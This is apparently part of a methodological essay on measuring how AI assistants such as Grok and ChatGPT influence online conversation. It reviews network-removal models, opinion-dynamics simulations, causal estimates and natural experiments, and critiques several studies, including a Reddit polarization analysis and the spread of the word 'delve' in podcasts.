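A reply that slows the spread of one post may not change what the person who wrote that post does next. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) compared X users whose posts received notes with matched users whose posts had notes proposed but never displayed. Over the four weeks after a first note, the amount users posted changed by an estimated −0.1%, with a margin of error of just under three percentage points. There was no significant overall change in the number of misleading posts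 either, but the quarter of users who had been posting the most misleading material increased their posting by 10.2%. An evaluation of an assistant's corrections could track the same users for several weeks, since a fall in reposts of one false claim would matter less if the user who made it responded by posting more false claims.

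## Removing the assistant in a model of the network

A synthetic control estimates *Y*(0) from similar posts that never received the treatment. When an assistant is active across a whole platform, few untouched conversations are left for comparison. Researchers can instead build a model of the network, delete an account from it and calculate what changes. They can do this in three ways, each of which measures something different.

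Structural removal deletes an account from a recorded network and counts the reposts or connections lost with it. Opinion-model removal simulates where people's opinions would settle with and without the account. Network causal inference fits a statistical model of how people's behaviour varies with their exposure to an account, then predicts what they would have done with a different history of exposure. Researchers developed these methods to study bots, propagandists and partisan celebrities, so applying them to an assistant requires further assumptions.

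### Deleting an account and counting the losses

DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, used a form of structural removal called network dismantling, which deletes accounts one at a time. From a 10% sample of public tweets from January to October 2020, they kept the 2.4 million that linked to any of 738 untrustworthy sites. They ranked accounts by their behaviour in the first two months, then deleted them in that order from the retweet network of the next eight. The share of retweets lost with account *i* is

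*M*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ / Σₖⱼ *w*ₖⱼ

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the number of times account *j* retweeted *i*'s posts linking to those sites, and the denominator is the total for all accounts.

Deleting the ten accounts whose links got the most retweets in the first two months removed 34.3% of later retweets. Deleting the top 1,000, about 0.25% of accounts, removed more than 70%. Follower counts were a much worse guide, since deleting the ten most-followed accounts removed almost none.

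These figures show who originated the material, and the ranking predicted this well for months ahead. They don't show how much less of it people would have shared if the accounts had disappeared, because some people would have found the same articles elsewhere. Deleting the accounts would also remove a lot of other content. Among the superspreaders ranked by retweets whose accounts were still active, only 3% of the median account's links went to untrustworthy sites.

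Structural removal could easily underestimate an assistant's influence. Deleting Grok from the Sanders thread would remove its reply and any reposts of it, but leave every post in which a user repeated the Yemen claim in their own words. Also deleting everything posted underneath Grok's reply could overestimate its influence, because some of those users would have argued about the photographs anyway.

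### Simulating opinions with and without an account

Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks*, tried to estimate how far bots shift opinions. In their model, every user has an opinion between 0 and 1 and posts at their own rate. Each post moves the followers' opinions a little towards the one it expresses. Some accounts are "stubborn", meaning that they post but never change their minds. The other users' opinions eventually settle at

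θᵢ = Σ λⱼθⱼ / Σ λⱼ

where θ is an account's opinion, λ is its posting rate, and the sums cover the accounts that user *i* follows. Each person ends up at the average of the accounts they follow, and frequent posters count for more. The stubborn accounts determine where everyone settles, and other people's starting opinions make no difference.

Suppose that an assistant is fixed at 1 and a human source is fixed at 0. User A follows the assistant, the human source and user B, while B follows only A and the human source. If everyone posts equally often, then

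*A* = (1 + 0 + *B*) / 3 and *B* = (*A* + 0) / 2

Opinions settle at 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, a mean of 0.3. B's opinion moves even though B never sees the assistant, so the model includes indirect effects that comparing exposed and unexposed people would miss. Deleting the assistant leaves the human source as the only fixed account, and both users settle at 0. The assistant's measured impact is therefore 0.3.

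Generalized harmonic influence centrality is the same calculation for any set of accounts *S*:

Δ(*S*) = (1/*n*) Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ′)

Here θᵢ is a user's settled opinion with *S* in the network, θᵢ′ is their opinion with *S* removed, and the sum covers the *n* users who are neither stubborn nor in *S*. An earlier measure, harmonic influence centrality, sets one account's opinion to 1 and every other stubborn account's to 0. The generalized version uses the opinions accounts express and can be applied to a whole group at once.

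To apply it to Twitter, the team trained a neural network to score the opinion in each tweet and averaged the scores for each user. They treated a user as stubborn if the average was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, or if their detector classed the account as a bot.

| Discussion on Twitter | Users | Share classed as bots | Estimated shift caused by bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 US presidential debate | 77,563 | 0.5% | 0.15 against Trump |
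| Brexit, 2018–19 | 104,755 | 5.6% | Close to zero |
| Yellow Vest protests, 2019 | 40,456 | 12.0% | 0.24 in favour of the protests |

The number of bots was a poor guide to their estimated effect. In the debate network, pro-Trump bots outnumbered anti-Trump bots, yet the bots lowered the estimated mean opinion from 0.58 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 is fully pro-Trump. Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues attribute this to the anti-Trump bots' higher activity. The median anti-Trump bot posted 475 tweets, compared with 318 for the median pro-Trump bot. When they gave every account the same posting rate, the bots shifted opinion very slightly towards Trump.

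Setting posting rates equal also changed the mean opinion without bots, from 0.58 to 0.23. This is a problem because a single assumption about whom people listen to moved the baseline by 0.35, more than twice the estimated effect of the bots.

The estimate also depends on how a stubborn user is defined. As the team widened the stubborn range at each end of the scale from 0.075 to 0.15, the bots' estimated effect on the debate network fell from 0.19 to 0.05. Nearly all of that change was in the counterfactual mean without bots, which fell from 0.61 to 0.48, while the mean with them rose only from 0.42 to 0.43. The team considers the results robust for narrower ranges and argues that a wide range includes people who aren't really stubborn. That argument is reasonable, but nobody knows what the cutoff should be.

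The team checked the model against opinions in users' tweets. In the debate network, the modelled mean was 0.42 and the mean from tweets was 0.40, but the correlation across users was only 0.43. In the Yellow Vest network, the correlation was 0.78, but the means were 0.41 and 0.52, a gap nearly half the size of the bots' estimated effect. These checks cover only the network with bots in it, so a model could match that network closely and still be wrong about what would happen without the bots.

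*Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* reports that bots promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory had less impact per bot than other partisan bots, probably because the QAnon bots' followers already agreed with them. An assistant that mostly tells people what they already think would score low for the same reason, even if its answers made them more confident or more willing to post. The study also calculated a separate equilibrium for each day's active users, which assumes that opinions settle within a day.

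### Estimating extra posts from exposure

Network causal inference can use an outcome that platform data records directly. Smith, Kao and colleagues (2018), in *Influence Estimation on Social Media Networks Using Causal Inference*, studied tweets about #MacronLeaks, the release of documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign just before the 2017 French presidential election. They defined an account's impact as the average number of extra tweets per account that its participation generated:

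ζⱼ = (1/*N*) Σ [*Y*ᵢ(*j* takes part) − *Y*ᵢ(*j* does not)]

*Y*ᵢ is the number of tweets that account *i* posts on the subject, and the sum covers all *N* accounts in the network. Only one of the two values is observable for each account, so the team estimated the other with a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts. With exposure limited to direct links, it is

log λᵢ = τ*Z*ᵢ + τγ*s*ᵢ + β*x*ᵢ + μ + εᵢ

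Here λᵢ is the expected number of tweets and *Z*ᵢ is 1 if account *i* is a source of the story. The term *s*ᵢ measures the account's exposure to sources through the network, τ is the effect of being a source, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that effect passes along a link. The remaining terms cover the account's popularity and community (*x*ᵢ), the general level of activity (μ) and unexplained variation (εᵢ). The full model adds exposure through chains of two or more links.

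Exposure enters the model as *s*ᵢ = log(1 + *e*ᵢ), where *e*ᵢ is the estimated strength of influence from sources, so each additional exposure adds less than the one before. Suppose *e*ᵢ is 3, τ is 0.5 and γ is 0.4 (all invented). The exposure term is then 0.5 × 0.4 × log 4, or 0.28, which raises the expected number of tweets by 32%. Someone who would have posted two tweets posts about 2.6. The source's impact is the average of this difference across all accounts.

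The method ranked accounts quite differently from measures of activity or centrality. Two anonymised accounts had each posted about 260 tweets and received more than 50,000 retweets, but one had an estimated impact of 0.05 and the other 4.84. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to the second account's position as a bridge to French-speaking users. @Pamela_Moore13, which Russia's Internet Research Agency ran under a false identity, posted only four tweets but had an estimated impact of 4.16.

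In a network of 5,370 accounts, an impact of 4.16 means more than 22,000 extra tweets. Estimates for different accounts can't sensibly be added, because each calculation treats one account as the only source. The five largest in the published table would total about 110,000 tweets, some of which could be counted more than once. An evaluator who summed such estimates for an assistant and several news outlets could likewise attribute the same posts to all of them.

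A later version, *Automatic detection of influential actors in disinformation networks* (Smith, Kao and colleagues, 2020), put the estimator at the end of a largely automated system that finds a story, classifies the accounts spreading it and maps their retweets. The team applied the system to unsubstantiated claims about Macron's finances. In the English-language network of 1,897 accounts, @Pamela_Moore13 had an estimated impact of 1.65, compared with 0.41 for an ordinary account with similar activity.

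Smith and colleagues cite US congressional records and press reports as corroboration. Those sources confirm that the Internet Research Agency ran @Pamela_Moore13 and that several other high-scoring accounts were prominent in spreading the story, but not the number of extra tweets. An impact of 1.65 across the network implies about 3,100 tweets, or roughly 100 for each of the 31 retweets listed for the account. People who read the posts without retweeting them could explain some of the difference, but a figure this large needs a separate test.

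### Assumptions behind the causal estimate

One of the estimator's two assumptions about confounding is that, once the model accounts for the network and users' recorded characteristics, which accounts became sources is unrelated to how much people would have posted in either case. Smith and colleagues argue that they satisfy this assumption by considering each account in turn as a possible source. This assumption would be much harder to defend for Grok, because users call it into threads where people are already arguing.

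The other assumption is that, after the same adjustments, who influences whom is unrelated to how much people would have posted. The 2018 analysis adjusted for popularity and language. The later paper proves that adjusting for network features, such as the number of links and community membership, is enough if those features account for the whole relationship. That condition is hard to meet because, as Shalizi and Thomas showed, homophily on any unrecorded trait, such as distrust of Macron, would still count as influence.

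Estimating influence from retweets adds to the difficulty. Someone determined to spread the story would retweet many accounts and post a lot themselves, so they would look both heavily influenced and highly active. Adjusting for popularity and community removes only part of this bias. In the 2018 paper, Smith and colleagues acknowledge that modelling may not remove all the bias and call for rigorous checks. They also note that they studied only people who had joined the conversation, which leaves out people whom exposure might have drawn in or put off.

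### When people and platforms respond

The example with users A and B shows how much an opinion model's result depends on what happens after the assistant is removed. Each row below changes one thing in the original example.

| Change to the example | Mean with assistant | Mean without | Measured impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| A replaces the assistant with a source at 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
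| The platform shows the source at 0.8 to both users | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| A gives the assistant a weight of 10% instead of a third | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| The assistant's replies average 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| The assistant repeats A's own opinion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting an account while keeping every other link fixed assumes that nobody looks for a substitute. If A turns to another source at 0.8, A settles at 0.32 and B at 0.16, and the assistant's impact is four fifths smaller than it would be with no substitute. This smaller figure is the assistant's impact relative to the source A would have used instead.

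The ranking algorithm may also respond to the assistant's removal. In the third row, the platform fills the gap by showing the source at 0.8 to B as well as A. Opinions end up further from the human source than they were with the assistant, so the assistant's measured impact becomes negative. An outsider can't predict this response without knowing how the platform ranks posts, and even the platform might need to run an experiment to find out.

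Listening weights are a particular problem for Grok. Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues weight accounts by how often they post, and Grok was posting about 314,000 replies a day in autumn 2025. If someone followed Grok and 1,000 people who each posted ten times a day, the formula would give Grok 97% of the weight in that person's opinion, although they would see hardly any of its replies. Weights based on views would be better but still imperfect. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), which models networks of AI agents, separates a source's influence from the exposure the network makes possible.

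A single fixed opinion is a reasonable way to model a bot that repeats a slogan, but an assistant's replies vary with the question, the thread and sometimes the user. If half of Grok's replies support a claim and half reject it, their average could be 0.5 even though every reader sees a firm verdict. An assistant that agrees with each user has no impact in this model, because averaging an opinion with itself doesn't change it. In reality, agreement might make the user less willing to listen to others.

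The model also leaves out people's attachment to their original views. Suppose A and B both start at 0.5 and always give that starting opinion half the weight. The mean is then 0.42 with the assistant and 0.33 without it, so the impact is 0.09 instead of 0.30. Stubborn accounts have so much influence in the original model partly because nobody else has any lasting opinion.

### Models that include AI

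Some recent models no longer treat an AI system as an account with a fixed opinion. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) instead model a system that rewrites or explains what people say to each other. They first asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts while preserving the original meaning. The edited posts tended to lean in a particular direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

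In the simplest version of their model, a post expressing opinion *x* appears to readers as

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν

where ν is the position the AI pulls posts towards and 1 − *m* is the strength of the pull. The AI acts like an "invisible neighbor" to everyone in the network. There is no account to delete, so removing its influence means setting *m* to 1, which leaves every post as its author wrote it.

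Small edits can add up in this model. Suppose everyone starts with an opinion of 0.5, which they weight at 20%, and weights what others appear to say at 80%. If the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 1, it changes a post at 0.5 to 0.55. But people respond to the edited posts, the AI edits their replies too, and the average opinion settles at 0.64. The final shift is nearly three times as large as the first edit. The model is a useful way to represent assisted writing, which account deletion misses entirely, but the result depends on how much people change their minds when they read each other's posts.

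Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested Grok's "Explain this post" feature using the implementation X released. On abortion, Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice posts, and the team traced this to one of X's instructions. Researchers could therefore use a model of the network to compare the feature with and without that instruction.

In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) let the assistant's position vary with the user. They simulated 50,000 group discussions, using language models to play both the people and the assistant. Each simulated person rated a controversial statement, saw another person's view and sometimes the assistant's, and then rated the statement again, for seven rounds. An assistant instructed to agree or disagree had more influence when it was given a profile of the user. A neutral assistant had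 more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed groups. These results suggest that a single score for an assistant would hide large differences between audiences.

The simulated people may not behave like real ones, and Grisold and Schneider present their results as hypotheses to test. The choice of language model also affects how agents behave. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that agents running on DeepSeek V3 followed classical averaging models closely, while those running on Mistral Large tended to diverge from them.

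Measuring only the mean opinion can also miss an important change in how much people agree. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated populations of AI agents and found that making up to 10% of them stubborn moved the final mean by at most 0.15. With one small model, however, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7%. Generalized harmonic influence centrality would be modest in that case because it measures only the shift in the mean. An evaluator could also calculate the spread of opinions with and without the assistant.

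### Testing predictions against real withdrawals

A real withdrawal can test a removal model, which could fit existing data well and still be wrong. Before a planned ban or feature closure, an evaluator would fit the model, publish its predictions and state which substitutes it allows for. Afterwards, they would compare those predictions with what people posted and with a simple forecast that continues earlier trends. In the A and B example, a mean near 0 after withdrawal would favour the model without substitution, while a mean near 0.24 would favour the one in which A finds another source.

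Separate predictions for groups with different exposure to the assistant would make the test more demanding. If the assistant influences opinions, people who saw it often should change more than people who rarely did, and the contacts of those who saw it often should change somewhat too. The evaluator would also need to give opinions time to settle, since an outage of a few hours provides little evidence about a model's long-run equilibrium.

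Researchers could also study past removals. By the time DeVerna and colleagues analysed 250 superspreaders, Twitter had suspended 111 of them. A researcher with the suspension dates could compare the predicted loss of retweets with the actual loss and see how many retweets moved to other accounts. LinkedIn has also closed the post-improvement feature that Tsirtsis and colleagues used as an example. If AI edits had been shifting opinions there, posts by the feature's former users should have moved back towards their earlier positions, unless those users started editing their drafts with ChatGPT instead.

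## Launches, bans and outages as natural experiments

Launches, bans and outages change people's access to an assistant, so researchers can observe how people respond instead of assuming it. Such an event is a natural experiment if researchers don't control it and its timing is unrelated to the conversation they are studying. ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 comes close, since hardly anyone posting online could have expected it.

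Public conversation would have changed in the winter of 2022–23 even if ChatGPT had not launched, because of elections, holidays and news. Difference-in-differences estimates this background change from a comparison group. Synthetic control estimates it from a weighted average of comparison units, as in Slaughter and colleagues' study of Community Notes.

### The same forum a year earlier

The difference-in-differences calculation is

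effect = (*T*₂ − *T*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁)

where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the outcome before and after the event in the group it affected, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the outcome at the same points in the comparison group. Suppose that hostile comments fall from 20% to 15% in the affected group and from 30% to 28% in the comparison group (invented figures). The estimated effect is −5 − (−2), or −3 percentage points. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the event.

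Almost every English-speaking forum gained access to ChatGPT on the same day, which leaves few obvious comparison groups. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) compared Reddit's r/politics with itself a year earlier. They measured how comments changed between the three months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and the three months after, then subtracted the change across the same date in 2021. Their data contains 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people, all of whom had commented between June and the start of December 2021.

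They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by its use of phrases that Democrats or Republicans favoured in congressional speeches in 2021. "Gun violence" counts as liberal and "gas prices" as conservative. They then classed each commenter as liberal-leaning, conservative-leaning or neutral based on their average score between June and the start of December 2021.

Relative to the previous year, liberal-leaning authors' comments moved 0.0030 towards the liberal end after the launch, and conservative-leaning authors' comments moved 0.0026 towards the conservative end. Neutral authors' comments barely moved. Hostility fell by about 0.004 in both partisan groups, from an average of around 0.5. Toxicity fell by about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, though this was significant only at the 10% level. Wang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made political discussion both more polarized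 and more civil.

The change in slant is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. They call it substantial because it would move a median comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. But at least half of all comments in the data score exactly zero, so even a tiny shift moves a comment past a large number of others.

It is also unclear how well the score captures political positions. Wang and colleagues compared it with seven other classifiers, and the closest match shared only about 0.1% of its variation. "Money laundering" is on the Republican list, so a liberal who accuses Donald Trump of it scores as conservative. Conservative-leaning authors wrote about 60% more comments than liberal-leaning ones, which is surprising for a forum with a strongly liberal reputation. The score may mostly reflect what people were discussing.

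### Which year changed?

Adding up the published regression coefficients gives the change across 30 November in each year separately.

| | 2021–22, no ChatGPT | 2022–23, ChatGPT launch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant, liberal-leaning authors | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Slant, conservative-leaning authors | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
| Slant, less active liberal-leaning authors | +0.0084 | +0.0002 | −0.0082 |
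| Slant, less active conservative-leaning authors | −0.0073 | −0.0001 | +0.0072 |
| Hostility, liberal-leaning authors | −0.0002 | −0.0041 | −0.0039 |
| Hostility, conservative-leaning authors | −0.0002 | −0.0045 | −0.0043 |

Neither side became noticeably more extreme after ChatGPT's launch. The polarization estimate comes almost entirely from the previous winter, when both sides moved towards the centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a departure from the 2021 pattern, not an absolute divergence. Their conclusion therefore depends on whether authors would have moved towards the centre again in 2022 without ChatGPT.

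There is good reason to think they wouldn't have. Wang and colleagues classified authors using a period that includes all of September to November 2021, which is also the "before" period of the comparison year. This overlap can produce regression to the mean, in which people selected for an unusual score tend to score closer to average the next time.

Suppose nobody on the forum has any political leaning and every comment scores 0.1 or −0.1 at random. Someone whose only comment in autumn 2021 scores 0.1 counts as conservative-leaning. That person's later comments average zero, so the conservative group's average falls from 0.1 to 0 that winter. It is still 0 in autumn 2022 and the following winter. Difference-in-differences gives (0 − 0) − (0 − 0.1), or +0.1. The same calculation gives −0.1 for the liberal group, so the forum appears to have polarized although nobody changed.

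Wang and colleagues adjusted for fixed differences between authors, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the selection distorts each author's score in only one period. They also ran three falsification tests with false launch dates.

The first false launch date was a year before the real one, so the winter of 2021–22 replaced the launch winter and 2020–21 became the comparison. Slant hardly changed across 30 November 2020, when the periods before and after that date both fell outside the classification window. It moved about 0.003 towards the centre across 30 November 2021, as the window closed. The drift in 2021–22, the comparison winter for the real launch date, was therefore not a pattern that returns every winter.

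Another test used a false date six months early, at the end of May. In 2021, just as the classification window opened, liberal-leaning authors moved 0.0033 away from the centre and conservative-leaning authors moved 0.0018 away from it. At the same point in 2022 they barely moved. In the remaining test, Wang and colleagues used the midterm elections of 8 November 2022 and found only small shifts, both in the liberal direction. In 2021 the weeks on either side of 8 November were all inside the window, so regression to the mean would have had little effect.

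Wang and colleagues reasonably read these tests as evidence against an existing trend towards polarization. But the tests don't rule out regression to the mean, and the first two show the pattern it would produce.

Other results also fit this explanation. The estimated effect is about four times as large for less active authors, whose average scores are based on fewer comments and so vary more by chance. It is also about 20 times as large for the most extreme third of liberal-leaning authors as for the most centrist third. Polarization appeared as soon as ChatGPT launched, which is fast for an effect of a new product but expected if the cause is a classification window that closed on the same date a year earlier.

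Wang and colleagues attribute the larger effect among less active authors to greater use of ChatGPT, partly because those authors' comments became about three words longer relative to the previous year. Most of that difference comes from the comparison year. Less active liberal-leaning authors wrote comments 3.2 words shorter after November 2021 and 0.2 words shorter after ChatGPT's launch. Selection could also explain this, because a long comment is more likely to contain one of the partisan phrases used to assign its author to a group.

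Regression to the mean therefore explains the polarization result better than ChatGPT does. A reanalysis could check this by classifying authors before each comparison begins, using data from June to August 2021 for one year and June to August 2022 for the other.

The drop in hostility is more likely to be real, since Wang and colleagues didn't group authors by hostility and the drop came in the winter of ChatGPT's launch. Its cause is less certain. The "before" period included the midterm campaign, and arguments may have cooled after the election. The published falsification tests cover only slant. The hostility score measures how close a comment's wording is to the word "hate", so it could also have dropped because people were discussing different news.

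Hostility fell most among the most active commenters, who show few signs of using ChatGPT, and it also fell in comments that Wang and colleagues classified as human-written. They suggest that polite AI comments changed the tone of the forum for everyone. A calmer month of news would also have affected everyone, and that explanation requires no assumption about how many AI comments people saw.

### When a label covers 30% of comments

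The same paper's explanation for polarization is that assistants tend to agree with whatever they are responding to. The paper reports that "LLM-assisted" replies moved further than human replies towards the position of the post they answered. This finding would be useful even if overall polarization hadn't changed, but it depends on correctly identifying the AI replies.

Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's old detector for GPT-2 text. It gave the average comment a 28.6% probability of being written by a human. Taken literally, that would mean machines wrote most comments on r/politics, even though three quarters of the study period came before ChatGPT. The team instead ranked comments by this probability and labelled the lowest 30% as LLM-assisted.

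This rule labels 30% of comments as AI-written, whatever the true share is. La Cava and colleagues never found more than 1.28% AI text among longer comments in r/politics. If that were the true share, and the detector put every AI comment in the bottom 30%, AI would have written only about 4% of the labeled comments.

The rule would probably class the paper's own example as human, even though the comment's author openly pasted in an answer from ChatGPT. The paper gives the comment a human probability of 0.13. A quarter of all comments scored below 0.009 and half below 0.165, so 0.13 is probably above the cutoff for the lowest-scoring 30%.

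Wang and colleagues report similar results with cutoffs of 10% and 50%, and argue that random errors average out over millions of comments. But the detector's errors appear to be related to length, so they may not average out. The comments it labels as AI are longer, and a long reply has more room to repeat phrases from the post above it. Someone who mentions gas prices several times under a story about gas prices will seem to have moved towards a conservative position. Repeating the analysis on replies from autumn 2021 would show whether low-scoring comments already echoed the posts they answered before ChatGPT existed.

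### Following "delve" through podcasts

Detectors look for AI text, whereas Yakura and colleagues looked for ChatGPT's influence in unscripted human speech. Before examining the podcasts, they needed to know which words ChatGPT favours. They had three OpenAI models edit scientific abstracts with instructions such as "Please polish this text", then compared the share of abstracts containing each word before and after editing:

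score = log[*a* / (1 − *a*)] − log[*h* / (1 − *h*)]

Here *a* is the share of edited abstracts that contain the word and *h* is the share of originals that do. A hypothetical word found in 0.1% of originals and 10% of edited versions would score 4.7. Nobody knows what mix of models and prompts the public used, so the team calculated scores under 1,000 random mixes and took the median. The highest-scoring word was "delve", and in one set of abstracts, GPT-3.5's edits multiplied its odds of appearing by about 380.

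The team started with 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes. They kept those with at least two speakers and several exchanges, then used an audio classifier to remove scripted conversations. They trained the classifier on 399 episodes that three people had rated for hesitations, repetitions and other signs of unplanned speech, and it was about 90% accurate. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of conversation.

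They also transcribed every episode with the same software. In YouTube's own transcripts, they had noticed that "um" became more common from May 2020, probably because YouTube changed its transcription system. A similar change near ChatGPT's launch could have been mistaken for a change in how people speak.

For each word that ChatGPT favours, the researchers built a synthetic control from other words. They excluded the word's 20 closest neighbours in meaning, because if people started to say "delve" instead of "explore", a comparison with "explore" would exaggerate the effect. They also excluded words that ChatGPT uses much more or less often than people do. They then took the 100 remaining words whose use had followed the most similar path over the six years before the launch, and weighted them to match the favoured word as closely as possible.

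The control for "delve" is 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma" and 11% "Mars", with smaller weights on a few other words. These words have little in common, but the control only needs to match "delve" in usage.

| Podcast category | "Delve" relative to control, months 13–18 after launch | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
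| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sports | −7% | −38% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

The 44% rise has a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. In the sample of all categories, the interval around the 9% rise runs from −15% to +32%, so there is little evidence that "delve" spread to podcasts in general. The later fall is also uncertain. In science and technology podcasts, the data is compatible with "delve" having returned to its normal level.

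### Testing the synthetic control

A synthetic control can stop matching by chance, so Yakura and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of the 100 comparison words as if it were the favoured one. They measured how much worse each match became after the launch. The match for "delve" worsened the most, which gives a *p*-value of 1/101, or 0.010, the lowest possible with 100 comparison words.

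They also repeated the test for 28 months that were too early for ChatGPT to have had an effect. For the 36 highest-scoring words, they estimated how much growth relative to the controls had accelerated after each month. The average acceleration was close to zero, and it rose clearly only when the test reached the actual launch.

The pattern across all 36 words is more persuasive than the rise of "delve" alone. Relative to their controls, 28 words became more common, 13 of them clearly, and only two clearly declined. The average increase remained when the team left out "delve". The rise of "delve" itself changed little when they removed the ten podcasts where it came up most often.

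One weakness is that ChatGPT may have changed the use of the comparison words too. Yakura and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do, but they can't eliminate it. If ChatGPT made every comparison word slightly more common, the estimate for "delve" would be too low.

The decline of "delve" is also hard to explain. It began around the middle of 2024, as the word became known as a mark of AI writing, but OpenAI's models changed too. GPT-4o still strongly favoured "delve", while GPT-5, released in August 2025, uses it less than people do. GPT-5 came out too late to have started the decline, but any fall since its release could be due to people avoiding a word they associate with ChatGPT or being influenced by ChatGPT's reduced use of it.

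Comparing speech before and after the launch can't show whether speakers picked up words from ChatGPT itself or from colleagues who used it. But it includes both routes in ChatGPT's total effect, whereas comparing users with non-users can miss the indirect one. The team's picture-game experiment tested the direct route by randomly choosing which synonyms the chatbot used, so participants' existing habits can't explain the result.

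Participants still preferred the chatbot's words after three minutes of unrelated puzzles. When they had to choose between two synonyms, 63% of their choices matched the chatbot's, where 50% would mean no effect. Only 15 people noticed anything about its vocabulary. But the chatbot had repeated each word in four rounds of the game, and the whole test took place in one session, so the experiment can't show how long the habit lasts.

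### Vocabulary as a tracer

"Delve" is a useful marker of ChatGPT's influence because the researchers knew from separate evidence that ChatGPT favoured it, and few other events would make people say it more. When they searched for the biggest changes in vocabulary without considering which words ChatGPT favours, the steepest declines were in "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus", while "GPU" and "Python" rose. Those changes reflect the news and the technology industry, but a study of all vocabulary could easily have attributed them to ChatGPT.

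The spread of a word like "delve" shows where AI assistants have influenced people's language, but not whether they have also changed people's opinions. A podcast guest can use "delve" to argue for or against gun control. People also have little reason to resist a synonym, but they may resist a political argument that conflicts with their views. The 44% rise therefore can't be converted into a change in opinion.

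Researchers could also track arguments and factual errors, which would be closer to opinion than vocabulary is. They would ask several assistants about a policy, identify reasons or examples that one assistant gives much more often than people do, and look for those in later conversations. An unusual factual error, such as Grok's claim that the Gaza photographs came from Yemen, would be even easier to follow.

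Tracing one assistant's influence has become harder since this study. For about 18 months, most chatbot users were talking to GPT-3.5. Now that several assistants are in wide use, a researcher needs words or arguments distinctive to one of them, and has to update the list whenever a company changes its model.

### Fewer notes and fewer questions

An assistant can also change conversation by taking over work that people used to do for each other. *@Grok Is This True?* found that submissions to Community Notes fell substantially when Grok began answering on X in early March 2025, as described in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026). People who would have written notes may have asked Grok instead.

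By contrast, when Bobek and colleagues compared individual posts, the number of Grok calls predicted neither requests for notes (*p* = 0.098) nor notes that raters judged helpful (*p* = 0.668). They analyzed 69,157 posts and adjusted for each post's subject, popularity and author.

Both findings can be right. If volunteers lose interest in Community Notes because Grok exists, they will write fewer notes on every post, including posts where nobody calls Grok. Comparing posts wouldn't reveal this decline. Every post in Bobek and colleagues' sample also had at least one call, so they could compare posts that had one call with posts that had many, but not with posts that had none. And a controversial claim attracts both Grok calls and notes, which could hide any tendency for one to replace the other.

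The fall in submissions is weak evidence too, because it is a before-and-after difference with no comparison group. Interest in fact-checking may have been declining since the 2024 US election. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that X introduced AI accounts in late 2025 to write notes alongside the volunteers, so data from then on also includes AI notes. Indicator reports that the AI accounts' share of helpful notes rose from 11% in December to about 18% in early January 2026, partly hiding a decline in the programme. A study of displacement should therefore count only notes written by people.

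X publishes its Community Notes data, so outsiders could attempt a better test by comparing languages or subjects in which people use Grok heavily with those in which they rarely do, before and after March 2025. If Grok displaced notes, submissions should have fallen most where Grok use grew most. Tracking individual contributors would help show whether the heaviest Grok users were the ones who stopped writing notes.

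The evidence from Stack Overflow is stronger because the comparison sites had less exposure to ChatGPT. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* estimated the 15.6% fall in posts by comparing Stack Overflow with Russian- and Chinese-language programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics sites, where early versions were less useful. A general decline in online forums would have affected those sites too. Some people on them did use ChatGPT, which would make the estimated fall too small.

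Within a week of ChatGPT's launch, Stack Overflow banned answers written with it, and moderators began to remove them. Some of the fall in answers may therefore reflect the ban, which complicates the estimate slightly. The number of questions is a better measure of displacement, since someone who gets a satisfactory answer from ChatGPT has no reason to post the question on Stack Overflow.

### When people lose access

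Bans and outages reverse the design by taking an assistant away.

| Event | What people lost | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow's ban, from December 2022 | Permission to post ChatGPT's answers | No fixed end |
| Italy's ban, spring 2023 | Access to ChatGPT from Italy | About four weeks |
| Suspension of Grok's account on X, August 2025 | Grok's public replies | Under an hour |
| Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, January 2026 | Access to Grok | A few weeks |

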